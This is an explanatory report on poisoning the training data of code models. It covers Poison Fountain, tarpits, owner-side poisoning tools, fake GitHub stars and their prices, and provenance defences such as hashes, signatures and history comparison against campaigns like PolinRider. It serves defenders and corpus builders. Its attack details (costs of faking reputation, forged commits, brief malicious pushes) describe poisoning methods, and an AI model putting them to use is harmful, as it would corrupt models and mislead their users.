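Some people publish material specifically to damage AI models. The best-known project is Poison Fountain, which launched around the turn of 2026. According to Futurism, the project's stated aim is to damage machine intelligence, which its website describes as a threat to humanity. An anonymous participant told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies, but that participant is the only source for the claim.

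Poison Fountain runs a web service that generates text and code containing deliberate errors. A participating website owner adds a few lines of configuration so that the site's server sends AI crawlers this material instead of the real pages. The developer does nearly all the work, and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Each version took effect on every participating site without any action by the owners.

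Participation in Poison Fountain seems modest. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer had written more than half of the posts on the project's Reddit forum. Across the 25 forums they studied, 45 threads discussed the project, and about 12 of those included a claim that somebody had deployed it.

Code on web pages is also the smaller source for most code models, which learn mainly from repositories. A tool called Slopinator wraps poisoned code in repositories and uploads them to GitHub, so the user doesn't have to do the work that FakeGit's operators did. Only two of the Reddit posts that Zhang and colleagues collected on actions against AI mention the tool. The researchers did not test it, because that would have meant opening accounts and publishing its output.

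They did check how much deliberately generated junk had reached Common Crawl. They started from eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such material, downloaded every page that Common Crawl had archived from them between January and June 2026, and confirmed the contents. Three addresses had output in the archive, with 704 captures in all:

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
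|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 |

Nepenthes and the blogger's program are tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time. Their pages are scrambled prose. Only Poison Fountain's output included code, which made up ten of its 14 documents. Those ten files were the only deliberately faulty code confirmed to have entered Common Crawl in six months.

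The true figure is almost certainly higher. Poison Fountain writes something new for every request, so nobody can find its output on other sites by searching for copies. The method also depends on Reddit users naming the addresses. Zhang and colleagues looked at two sites that nobody had disclosed in those forums, both run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit. They found 4,353 further documents from these sites in Common Crawl, nearly eight times as many as from the disclosed addresses. AI companies also run their own crawlers and do not publish what they collect.

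Volunteers also appear to contribute little. The tools' developers run all three sites in the table. The other five addresses yielded nothing. One blocked AI crawlers, and another built its pages in the visitor's browser, so the archive stored them empty. The only independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in Common Crawl.

A document captured by Common Crawl does not necessarily end up in a training corpus. Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb for 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had captured in 2025, and found one. The search could not show whether Poison Fountain's code reaches a training corpus, because FineWeb's crawls ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. Their test with the StarCoder2 pipeline could not show this either, because they fed the code in directly without publishing it first.

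### Owners who alter their own code

Programmers who object to AI training can also poison their own code. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce FunPoison, a tool that adds short fragments of working code to a project. The project still compiles, and the fragments run without affecting its results. They tested the tool by fine-tuning five code models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on data drawn from a set of 100,000 Java functions. They report that altering 10% of the training data was enough to suppress the usual improvement from fine-tuning. An earlier method, CoProtector, worked only when the owner altered the whole dataset, and most of its changes produced code that rarely compiled.

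The experiment assumes that a company fine-tunes an existing model on one owner's dataset. The owner controls every file and can easily alter a tenth of them. A general loss of quality probably depends more on the share of altered code than on the number of altered files, and a tenth of a pretraining corpus of 500 million files is 50 million, far more than any one owner has. Thousands of owners would have to act together. The result is therefore a warning mostly for people who fine-tune models on code from a few sources.

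Unlike someone who builds a fake repository, the owner also spends nothing on accounts, stars or a convincing history, because the project's own are genuine. However, the changes clutter the code that other programmers have to read. Xiao and colleagues suggest that owners supply clean copies to people who have permission to train, which means maintaining two versions. The altered files are awkward for a corpus builder because they come from the kind of established, honest projects that a reputation filter is meant to keep.

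### Buying an address that a dataset already lists

The price most often quoted for poisoning a large dataset, $60, comes from a different kind of attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images, so each would have cost roughly 0.15 cents.

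The attack was so cheap because people shared these datasets as lists of web addresses, and anyone who wanted to train on the images had to download them from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names had expired. An attacker could buy an expired domain, put a different image at the old address, and wait for the next person to download the dataset.

The $60 therefore bought control of addresses already listed in a dataset that people were using. The dataset's makers had chosen those addresses years earlier and had no reason to check them again. To get into a dataset, a new repository, by contrast, must be online when a crawler visits, meet the corpus builder's conditions and get through the curation pipeline, so an attacker can pay for all the preparation and still fail.

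The attack would also be hard to repeat on a corpus like The Stack v2, because Software Heritage keeps its own copies of the files and a substituted file would no longer match its hash. Expired domains are a more plausible risk for code taken from web pages. A domain's new owner could not change the copies Common Crawl had already stored, but later crawls might pick up whatever the new owner put at an address that once held respectable documentation.

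### Does a published file reach the corpus?

Publishing poisoned code is cheap, but nobody seems to have estimated how often published repositories get into a training corpus. For web comments, Graf and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.13%, which means an attacker would need to attempt about 190,000 comments to get 250 into a corpus. The rate for repositories could be far higher, since some corpus builders try to collect nearly all of public GitHub. It could also be close to zero for a builder with strict conditions. However, the ten-star minimum in *daVinci-LLM* would not have stopped every fake, since one FakeGit repository had 63 stars.

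A controlled test would be simple in principle. Researchers would publish harmless files with recognisable contents, in repositories that differ in age, popularity and number of accounts, and then look for them in the next release of an open corpus. None of the studies and investigations described here did this. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but they uploaded nothing to GitHub. The results of such a test would apply only to open corpora, because outsiders cannot search companies' private ones.

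A quicker check would be to look up the names of the malware campaigns' repositories in The Stack v3, for which Hugging Face crawled GitHub up to 7 August 2025. Island and the developer who found the 10,000 repositories have both published their lists. Some of the 10,000 had been online for over a year by mid-2026, so they were probably on GitHub during the crawl. The search would show how many fake repositories the crawler collected, and how many of their files remained in the training subset.

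## Can stars, forks and account history tell planted repositories from real ones?

Publishing a repository takes almost no time or money, but a new one has no stars, forks or outside contributors. If corpus builders only accepted files from repositories that looked established, an attacker would have to spend more time or money. How much more depends on which signals the builders use and how easily an attacker can fake them.

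### How corpus builders use reputation

The simplest rule is a minimum star count. For *YuLan* (2024), a language model trained partly on code, the developers crawled GitHub and first kept popular repositories, such as those with over 100 stars, ten times the minimum in *daVinci-LLM*. But they also took code from The Stack, which contains many files from repositories with no stars, so a file from a repository below their minimum could still enter the training data through The Stack.

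A builder could also use reputation as a sampling weight, including fewer files from obscure repositories rather than excluding them all. If the builder keeps every file from repositories with stars and a random fifth of the rest, an attacker who needs 250 unstarred files in the corpus would have to publish about 1,250. That is a small obstacle because publishing files takes so little effort. If the builder instead repeats popular code during training, planted files with bought stars will be repeated too.

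Curators can also use reputation to choose which copies of a file to keep, as Lozhkov and colleagues did for The Stack v2. Tu and colleagues likewise rank near-duplicates by stars. Neither rule affects a file that has no near-duplicates.

Dataset builders adopted filters based on signals like stars to find good code, not to stop attackers. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) still lists stars and community engagement among the usual quality filters. A user can star a repository with one click, without ever running the code. According to a 2018 study cited in *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (2026), three out of four developers consider a project's star count before using or contributing to it, which gives people a reason to fake stars.

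### Six million suspected fake stars

Merchants sell GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100, and some programmers trade them with each other. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) used StarScout, a tool that searches the public GitHub activity log GHArchive, to measure how common this is. The study covered July 2019 to December 2024, when users gave 326 million stars.

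StarScout looks for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository and takes at most one other action, in the same repository on the same day. Such an account may be a throwaway, but it could also belong to a real person who signed up, starred a friend's project and lost interest. StarScout therefore ignores these stars unless a repository has at least 50 of them, a common minimum order when buying stars.

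The other pattern is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time, as happens when a seller reuses accounts and promises quick delivery. StarScout searches for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within a 30-day window, which can differ between repositories. An exhaustive search would take too much computing, so it uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook deployed against fake likes. CopyCatch starts from a few repositories and enlarges the group step by step, which is fast but can miss groups.

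Together, the patterns matched 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories, 4.93 million of them through the group pattern. Many of the repositories' owners had probably not bought stars, because sellers' accounts also star well-known projects, apparently to look normal. He and colleagues kept only repositories that had at least one month with more than 50 suspected fake stars, making up over half of that month's total. Suspected fake stars also had to exceed 10% of all the repository's stars to date. This left 18,617 repositories, with 3.81 million suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts.

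Tools that detect fake stars are hard to check because outsiders can't know for certain which stars are fake. Hao He and colleagues tested StarScout on the malware network that Check Point exposed in 2024, rather than buying fake stars and giving money to the sellers. StarScout found 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of its 15,672 accounts.

To judge how often StarScout raises false alarms, the StarScout study checked how many of the 18,617 flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub. It found that 90.42% had, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This suggests that most of the flagged repositories were not ordinary projects, but it's only indirect evidence that their stars were fake. GitHub removes malware whether or not its stars are fake, and if a startup bought stars for a real product, its repository would probably stay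 online.

The problem grew quickly in 2024. Suspected fake stars made up at most about 1% of all stars in any month, but they went to relatively few repositories. In July 2024, 3,499 repositories had fake-star campaigns, or 16.66% of those that received at least 50 stars that month. That percentage leaves out repositories that had 50 stars in total but gained fewer in July. Most repositories with fake-star campaigns soon disappeared. Only 1,783 of the 18,617 were still online when the researchers checked, so a crawl of GitHub at that point would have included far fewer than the July figure suggests.

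Fake stars are also weak evidence of bad code. Many of the deleted repositories had names that advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues think most were disguised malware. But they classified only 31% as spam or phishing in a random sample of 299 repositories with fake stars that were still online, which excluded those that had trended on GitHub or published packages. Most of the rest appeared to be real tools, tutorials and AI projects whose owners wanted attention. The researchers did not look for code meant to poison training data.

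Fake stars do little to promote a repository. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After that, the association turned slightly negative. This might discourage a startup, but it hardly matters to someone poisoning training data, who only needs the star count to be high enough when the corpus builder checks it.

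### The price of passing a cut-off

He et al. list seven star sellers that they found through a Google search in July 2024. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $1.62 per star, with minimum orders of 20 to 100 stars. Most sellers promised delivery within a week, some within hours.

The table shows the cost of passing three cut-offs at those prices, assuming the repository starts with no stars and loses none of those bought for it. Because of the minimum orders, passing a cut-off of five stars costs as much as passing a cut-off of 20.

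| Minimum stars | One repository, lowest cost | One repository, highest-priced seller | 250 repositories, lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.40 | $81 | $600 |
| 50 | $6 | $81 | $1,500 |
| 500 | $50 | $810 | $12,500 |

The last column applies to an attacker who puts one poisoned file in each of 250 repositories. A star cut-off is applied to whole repositories, so an attacker could put all 250 files in one repository and buy stars for only that one. A corpus builder could make this harder by limiting the number of files accepted from each little-known owner.

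These are 2024 prices, and GitHub removes some fake stars, so an attacker may have to buy extra. Of three malicious repositories that He and colleagues describe, one had lost nearly all of its 149 fake stars, another still had more than 50 of 115, and the third had kept 175 of 197. But even at twice the price, passing a 50-star cut-off would cost $12. An operation the size of FakeGit, with thousands of accounts, could star its own repositories without buying any stars.

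Requiring forks as well as stars adds little, because projects with many stars tend to have many forks, as *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* notes. Attackers can probably buy forks too. For about 7% of the accounts in the fake-star campaigns, 52% of activity was starring and 44% was forking, which led He and colleagues to suspect that some merchants sell both.

A corpus builder could run StarScout and drop whatever it flags. False alarms would matter much less to the builder than to GitHub, which might punish an innocent developer. Dropping all 18,617 repositories that StarScout flagged would remove less than 0.01% of the 224 million in The Stack v3's crawl. But StarScout can't detect small purchases of stars. Its final step requires more than 50 suspect stars in one month, so it would miss an attacker who buys 20 to pass a cut-off of five or ten. The 81% recall doesn't apply to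 such purchases, because every repository in that test had more than 50 stars. One argument for a high cut-off is that it forces attackers to buy enough stars for a tool like StarScout to detect.

### What a cut-off costs honest projects

The loss of legitimate code is much better documented. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript files from the first version of The Stack. One model used the full 268 gigabytes, and another used only files from repositories with at least five stars, which left 83 gigabytes, or 31%. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars. Raising the minimum from five to ten would have removed only another 5% of the data.

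The model trained on starred code was worse at programming. Ben Allal and colleagues gave each model many attempts at short programming problems and estimated how often at least one of 100 attempts would pass the tests. The star filter lowered this rate by 3 to 6 percentage points in Java, JavaScript and Python. They also tested how often each model could exactly restore a line removed from a working program. With the star filter, the success rate fell from 64% to 54% in Java, from 61% to 57% in JavaScript and from 42% to 37% in Python.

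Repetition may explain part of the loss. Both models trained on 118 billion tokens, so the one with less data saw each file more than three times as often. But the gap appeared early in training, and Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that data quality also contributed.

*OpenCoder* repeated the test in 2024 with two models of 1.5 billion parameters. The model trained on starred code was better at predicting its own training data, but the model trained on unfiltered data again did better on programming tests. The paper suggests that starred code is cleaner but less varied, and it advises against using stars as a filter. Both experiments used small models, so the effect on a large one could differ. Neither measured whether code from starred repositories contains fewer vulnerabilities, which would matter more to a defender than a few points on a programming test.

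As a poison filter, a five-star minimum has a file-level false positive rate of more than 40% on this data. Its recall depends almost entirely on the attacker, and could range from nearly 100% if they ignore stars to nearly zero if they spend $2.40 on them.

Stricter rules remove even more repositories, as two studies that sampled active projects show, though neither sample was meant for training. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) started with repositories that had at least ten stars. Near the end of its filtering, it required at least 352 commits (saved sets of changes) and six watchers (users subscribed to a project's notifications). That step alone cut the sample from 127,171 repositories to about 40,800.

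*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined projects built on a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. A single search term matched 76,249 repositories. Requiring minimum numbers of stars, contributors and commits would have left 3,703 repositories in the whole study and excluded active projects run by one person. Such rules probably exclude the largest share of projects in new fields, where projects have had little time to build a history. A model trained on the remaining code might be much better at using older libraries than recent ones.

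Other developers judge each file instead of the repository. *Seed-Coder* trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to score code quality and discarded roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of files. This keeps far more legitimate code than a star minimum, but it doesn't require an attacker to build or buy a reputation.

A builder could also keep unstarred files, so that honest authors are not excluded, and use reputation to decide which files to inspect more closely. Slower checks could then concentrate on code that few people have looked at. An attacker could still buy stars, though, so that planted files are inspected less closely.

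### Signals that are harder to buy

Attackers can copy a long commit history, as malware operators have done when cloning real projects, even though it seems like better evidence than a star count. Such a clone could meet a minimum number of commits or contributors on its first day. *SIEVE* (2026), a tool that collects GitHub repositories for research, can require at least two contributors, a licence, published releases and a minimum amount of discussion. According to its documentation, a new repository can contain old code, so its creation date doesn't show when the code was written.

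GitHub records when each account opened, so an attacker can't fake an account's age. But attackers can hijack old accounts or buy them, and many sellers already have them. About two thirds of the accounts in the fake-star campaigns had starred projects in coordinated groups. He et al. found that these accounts stayed active about as long as ordinary accounts that star projects.

Contributions from independent people are more informative, if the builder checks who those people are. The campaign accounts rarely opened issues, proposed changes or commented, all of which take more effort to fake than a star. But about 15% of the accounts created repositories and uploaded code, and He and colleagues could not always tell these from real users. Language models can now write plausible bug reports and code reviews, so contributions may already be a weaker signal than in 2024.

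Use by other software is probably the hardest signal to fake. Of the 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns, He and colleagues could link only 229 to packages, the installable libraries that programmers download from registries such as PyPI and npm. These packages' repositories had a median of 380 stars, yet 70% of the packages had no other package depending on them. Socket, a security company that worked with the researchers, added the detector to its product and found affected packages in 283 of two million customer software inventories.

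An attacker could publish packages that depend on one another, so simply counting dependents would not be enough. A more robust measure would give more weight to dependents that are themselves widely used, and He and colleagues suggest that GitHub replace raw star counts with something similar. The larger problem for a corpus builder is that most legitimate code isn't a library. Nothing depends on the student's backup script, or on most coursework, research code and finished applications, so requiring a minimum number of dependents would remove nearly the entire corpus.

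Two tools from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, combine several signals. Scorecard runs automated checks on a project's security practices, such as whether someone reviews changes before they are merged. The Criticality Score estimates how important a project is from signals such as its age, contributors, recent activity and the number of projects that depend on it. Both could help a corpus builder identify well-run or widely used projects, but neither shows that the code is safe to train on. An attacker with two accounts can use one to approve the other's changes, and an important project can still contain insecure code.

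### Attackers who wait or take over a trusted project

An attacker who prepares a year ahead can meet any reasonable minimum for account age and build up a commit history with very little work. Waiting does much less to attract independent contributors or get independent projects to depend on the code, because other people have to take an interest in it. Hao He and colleagues describe a repository with 197 suspected fake stars that looked like an ordinary machine learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware.

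That repository shows a problem with judging files by reputation. Stars and age apply to the repository as a whole, but corpora such as The Stack v2 take its latest revision, so the files a crawler collects may be newer than nearly everything that earned the repository its reputation.

Corpus builders could also wait several months after collecting the code, check the repositories again, and drop any that GitHub had removed. Based on the deletion rates He and colleagues found, this might remove most of the repositories in fake-star campaigns, along with about 5% of others with at least 50 stars. The delay would also make the corpus several months older. The check would do little to remove code that is merely insecure, because GitHub has no obvious reason to delete it.

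Someone who takes over a trusted project inherits its real stars, age, contributors and dependents. In the XZ Utils case, discovered in March 2024, a contributor spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of a widely used compression library, then added a backdoor. He et al. found no evidence that fake stars played a part in attacks of this kind, and an attacker who controls a respected project doesn't need them. The planted files then pass every reputation cut-off and receive any extra weight given to popular code.

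Popular projects have more people who might notice a malicious change. A developer found the XZ backdoor within weeks of its release while investigating why logins had become slow. An insecure default that doesn't slow anything down could last much longer, but adding hundreds of poisoned files to a busy project would still be difficult to hide. An abandoned project with thousands of old stars is an easier target, since few people still read its changes. A corpus builder could reduce that risk by giving less weight to old stars and more to recent reviews by independent contributors, although this would also penalise legitimate projects that no longer need changes.

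## What can a file's recorded origin prove?

Provenance concerns the individual file rather than the whole repository, which is what reputation signals describe. A corpus builder might want to know whether the corpus copy of the student's backup script is the one the crawler collected, whether the student wrote it, and whether it is safe to learn from. A hash can show whether the copy has changed, and a signature gives partial evidence of who wrote it. No record of origin shows that the code is safe, but a good one lets the builder find and replace the script once somebody notices that it uses ECB.

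### Has the file changed since collection?

A file's hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Git, the version-control program that GitHub runs on, identifies every version of every file by its hash. It identifies a folder by hashing a list of the names and identifiers of everything in it. It identifies a commit by hashing a short record of the top folder's identifier, the previous commit's identifier, the author, the date and the message. One commit identifier therefore fixes the contents of the whole project at that moment and all the history before it. Altering a file in an old commit changes the identifier of that commit and of every later one.

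Software Heritage computes its own identifiers, called SWHIDs, in the same way for files, folders and commits. It also computes them for snapshots, which record what every branch of a repository pointed to when Software Heritage archived it. An SWHID contains no web address, so a researcher can use it to look up a file after the original repository has disappeared.

Git normally uses the SHA-1 hash function, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. To exploit this weakness, an attacker would have to prepare both files in advance. Nobody has publicly shown how to make a new file with the same hash as an honest programmer's existing file. A corpus builder can avoid the problem by also recording a stronger hash, such as SHA-256.

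A dataset manifest extends the idea to a whole corpus by listing every file with its hash. For the 528 million files of StarCoder2's main languages, the SHA-256 hashes would take up about 17 gigabytes. The publisher signs the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the signature, an intruder who replaced files on the download server could replace the list too.

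A dataset builder can publish each file's hash along with its address. If an attacker later gains control of the address and replaces the file, a user who downloads the replacement will find that its hash doesn't match and discard it. This check would have defeated the $60 attack on image datasets. It also discards every file that an honest owner has edited since it was indexed, which on the open web can be a lot. This is less of a problem for code, because the builder can request an exact commit instead of whatever is at the address today.

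The check can't help if the file was already poisoned in March. The builder hashes the poisoned script, the user downloads the same script, and the hashes match. The same problem applies to every repository that an attacker sets up before the crawler visits.

Hashes also stop matching once the curation pipeline edits a file. When StarPII replaces an e-mail address with a placeholder, the text's hash changes, so the builder has to store the original identifier with the processed text. If a language model then rewrites the file as an exercise or a dialogue, that stored identifier is the only reliable way to connect the result to its source.

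### Who wrote it, and when?

Every Git commit carries an author's name, an e-mail address and a date. Git copies the name and address from settings on the user's computer and lets the user choose the date, without checking any of them. Checkmarx's *Unverified Commits* warns that an attacker can forge both the identity and the date. GitHub uses the e-mail address to link a commit to a profile, so a stranger who enters a well-known developer's address can make that developer appear to be the author.

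Attackers have forged both author names and dates on commits. SC Media's *IronWorm malware, similar to Shai-Hulud, hits 57 projects across 9 organizations* describes a campaign in which an attacker made 57 malicious commits through one hijacked account. The attacker backdated several to match the last genuine commit in the repository. Others listed the AI model Claude as their author and had dates up to 13 years old, long before the model existed. GitHub's logs showed that the hijacked account had pushed them.

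An attacker can choose the date recorded in a commit, so a corpus builder who accepts only code committed before a certain year, perhaps to avoid recent attacks, can't reliably exclude them. The date an archive first recorded the file is much better evidence, because nobody can add a file to a visit the archive has already made. GitHub's logs of who pushed what are also harder to forge, but they identify an account, which someone other than its owner may be using.

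Developers can sign their commits to prevent impersonation. They create a pair of keys, register the public one with GitHub and sign each commit with the private one. GitHub marks the commit as verified if the signature matches. The signature covers the commit's contents, so changing a file afterwards invalidates it. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key approved exactly this version.

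Few projects and contributors sign enough of their commits for signatures to be good evidence of who wrote an entire commit history. A corpus builder who required signed commits would lose most public code, including nearly everything by beginners and hobbyists. GitHub also uses its own key to sign commits that people make through its website, so an intruder who edits a file there from a hijacked account gets a valid signature.

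An attacker who plants their own files has even less trouble, because they don't need to impersonate anyone. They can open an account, create a key and validly sign every poisoned script. The signatures help the corpus builder only after someone discovers one of the scripts, because the builder can then search for everything else signed with the same key.

### A correct record of a harmful file

Package registries have gone further than code hosts in recording origin. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, can attach a provenance attestation to a package, a signed statement of which repository and automated build process it came from. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* describes an October 2026 attack on a package called Tensorlake. An attacker pushed malicious files directly to the project's main branch under a maintainer's name. A day later, the project's own release process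 built a package from that branch and published it with a valid attestation. The files in the package matched those in the repository, and a rule to trust packages with valid attestations would have let it through.

The same month, attackers compromised a release of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. They added a password stealer during the build, so it was in the installable package but not in the public source on GitHub. A corpus builder would have collected the malware by unpacking the package but not by copying the repository, so a provenance record needs to identify which of the two a file came from.

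People can also keep access to a project after they no longer need it. In another attack that StepSecurity describes, an intruder took over the account of a former maintainer who could still write to one of Uber's public projects. The intruder pushed a malicious file directly to the main branch, bypassing Uber's code review. The account and its history were genuine, and the log correctly recorded which account had made the change.

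### PolinRider and the rewritten commits

PolinRider, a campaign that researchers link to North Korea, is a harder case because the attackers alter existing commits while keeping the recorded author, message and date. They first infect a developer's computer, for example with a take-home test from a fake employer. Their malware then uses the developer's own access to add harmful code to past commits and force-push the result, which replaces the public history instead of adding to it. ThreatRoundup cites a count by Apiiro of at least 7,609 affected GitHub repositories belonging to 2,330 accounts, mostly those of individual developers. Apiiro found that 2,040 of the repositories were hit between 27 October and 6 November 2026.

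Earlier that year, attackers had used the technique on hundreds of Python projects, including machine learning research code, starting on 8 March, according to The Hacker News' *GlassWorm Attack Uses Stolen GitHub Tokens to Force-Push Malware Into Python Repos* (2026). StepSecurity researchers said at the time that they knew of no other documented campaign that worked this way. The technique leaves no pull request (a proposal to merge a change, which other people can review) and no new entry in the list of commits on GitHub's website.

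These campaigns are closer to poisoned training data than FakeGit was, because the harmful part is source code inside real projects. In PolinRider's latest wave, the security company SafeDep found the same kind of 58-line Python program in 375 repositories. The attackers wanted passwords and cryptocurrency, but someone with the same access could have changed an encryption setting instead.

The author and date fields don't reveal the rewriting, but the commit identifiers do. Gridinsoft's *Malware Modified Your Git Commits?* explains that the underlying commit object changes even where the visible fields may look the same. A corpus builder who saved the identifier of the latest commit on an earlier visit can therefore detect the rewriting. In ordinary development, people add new commits on top of old ones, so the saved commit is still part of the history at the next visit, whereas after a rewrite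 it usually isn't.

Honest developers also rewrite public history, to tidy it up or to remove a password they published by mistake. Software Heritage's archive contains altered histories for 1.22 million of 111 million repositories, or about 1.1%. Even if all of PolinRider's repositories were among those 1.22 million, they would make up only about 0.6% of them, so a rewritten history is weak evidence of an attack. The builder doesn't have to determine which rewrites were malicious, though, because the pipeline could use the version from the earlier visit for every repository with a rewritten history. It would lose only the most recent changes to about one repository in a hundred.

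Comparing a repository's history with the one recorded on an earlier visit can reveal that an attacker rewrote it, but only if the crawler visited before the attack. Otherwise the crawler has only the rewritten history. A single crawl, like the one for The Stack v3, provides no earlier history to compare unless the builder looks the repository up in an archive such as Software Heritage. The comparison also can't detect an attacker who adds an ordinary new commit, because that leaves the old history intact.

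### The November attack and changes that lasted a minute

In November 2026 another attacker did add ordinary commits, then removed most traces of them. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the security company Aikido counted 4,837 hijacked accounts, which the attacker had used to open harmless-looking pull requests in 61,764 repositories to test for write access. About one in six requests went to repositories the account didn't own. The attacker then pushed a script that steals passwords and keys, and typically undid the change within a minute.

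The larger figures in some headlines count the test requests. *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that, by SafeDep's count, 8,093 repositories received the malicious change itself in less than two days. In 7,309 of them the attacker altered an existing workflow (a file of instructions that GitHub runs automatically), and in 771 the attacker used a script that runs when somebody installs the package. SafeDep searched only the main branches of public repositories, so the true number may be higher.

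The commits came from accounts with real permission to make them. According to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*, some of the attacker's access tokens were originally issued to an app that connects GitHub accounts to the hosting company Fly.io. These tokens let the app act as the user, so the attacker could too.

The quick clean-up makes the attack hard for the owners to investigate. A second iXBT article, *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub*, describes a malicious file that appeared at 14:01 and was gone by 14:05, and a project whose infected commits lasted about 50 seconds. It concludes that a repository's current state can't show whether the attacker was there.

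The attack would hardly affect a corpus that takes only the latest version of each file. If all 8,093 repositories were infected for five minutes and a crawler visited each of them once, at a random moment in the year, the expected number of infected copies in the corpus would be about 0.08, so most likely there would be none. The attack could be brief because the script needed only seconds to steal the keys, whereas poisoning a corpus requires the infected file to be there when the crawler visits.

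Even a short-lived change could end up in training data. If the attacker undid it with a second commit, the malicious version is still in the history, so a developer who trains on past commits would collect it. The second iXBT article reports that the Go language's package service now holds a cached copy of one infected commit. An attacker who could predict the crawler's visit would need to keep the change in place for only a few minutes. Visiting at unpredictable times, or keeping only files that were present on two separate visits, would make such timing much harder.

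### Would waiting have helped?

A corpus builder who waits before training to see which repositories GitHub deletes could also use that time to look for reports of compromised repositories. Software companies already use a similar delay for packages. StepSecurity's *Changelog* (2026) describes a setting that stops a project from using a new package version until it is a chosen number of days old. The infected LiteLLM release disappeared from its registry within about 100 minutes of being built, so a one-day delay would have avoided it.

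A builder would have had to wait longer for PolinRider. The wave that Apiiro dated ended on 6 November, and ThreatRoundup published its article on 27 November. A builder who crawled GitHub in early November and waited until the end of the month could have removed the repositories that researchers had identified by then, or used earlier versions of them. Owners don't always notice malicious code themselves. In the attack that reached Uber's project, StepSecurity found one repository that had contained a malicious workflow for more than a month.

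Nobody is likely to report a script just for using ECB, so even a long delay would help only if someone reviewed the code without being prompted by a report.

### Following one file through every public repository

Records of origin are most useful after someone has found a fault. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) used such records to look for files in The Stack v2 that programmers had since corrected, including in other people's repositories. They used World of Code, a research collection that covers most public projects and contains more than 26 billion distinct file versions.

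Suppose the student had copied the backup script from a larger project in 2019, and didn't hear when the project replaced ECB with a safe mode in 2021. The student's file is identical to the project's 2019 version, so it has the same hash. The corpus builder can look up that hash in World of Code to find every commit that changed this exact version in any project, including the larger project's 2021 commit, labelled in its message as a fix for weak encryption. The corpus builder can then replace the student's file with the corrected one.

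Jahanshahi and Mockus counted a change as a fix if its message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "patch". They searched separately for CVE numbers, the identifiers in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They examined the full dataset and a smaller version that had been through near-duplicate removal and further filters. Most of the percentages come from random samples of about 1 in 128:

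| | Full dataset | Smaller, filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct files | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Have a newer version somewhere | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those updates that were fixes | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| First version, never changed afterwards | 58.4% | 52.8% |
| Also found in other projects | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Share of those with a different earliest project | 67.4% | 61.8% |

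At these rates, roughly 17 million files in the full dataset and 1.3 million in the smaller one would have a later version that fixes something. A complete search of the smaller dataset found 19,944 files with a later commit mentioning a known vulnerability, and these commits included 6,947 different CVE numbers. Half of the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, so most of the fixes were probably available well before BigCode took its files from the archive in September 2023. The old versions probably remained because people had copied them into projects that nobody updated.

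The two columns don't show the effect of filtering alone. The smaller dataset should have been a subset of the full one, but Jahanshahi and Mockus found that the two lists overlapped by only 26%. The word search is also approximate. When they checked 20 of the supposed fixes by hand, three were not clearly fixes. A commit that mentions a vulnerability may also change harmless files, while many real fixes never mention a CVE number. Nobody has yet trained a model on the corrected files to see whether it writes safer code.

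The method takes little compute because it uses hashes and commit messages without analysing the code. It is weak against deliberate poison because somebody has to publish a correction first, and an attacker has no reason to do so. It might catch hijacked files after their owners clean them up, but only if the owners make a new commit. If they force-push the old history instead, no commit links the infected version to the clean one.

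Files that nobody has changed since they were first committed are a possible warning sign. Jahanshahi and Mockus infer that such code may have seen little use or testing. Planted files would often belong to this group, but so does more than half of The Stack v2. Excluding the group would therefore remove even more legitimate code than a five-star minimum would.

Their results also show how unreliable a recorded origin can be even without an attack. Of the files that appeared in several projects, about two thirds had appeared earlier in a different repository from the one named in The Stack v2. World of Code uses commit dates to identify which project came first, so someone who backdates a copy could appear to be the original author. A wrong origin mainly creates licensing problems when the code is harmless, but if the file is poisoned, it could lead the builder to trust the wrong repository.

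### Recalling a file once somebody finds it

If a researcher publishes the hash of a poisoned file, a builder can look up every identical copy in a corpus of any size, whatever its name or repository. A list of affected repositories also helps if the corpus records where each file came from. In a case like PolinRider, the builder needs both, because copies of the same planted program would share a hash, but the malware also adds lines to the owner's existing files, and those files differ in every project.

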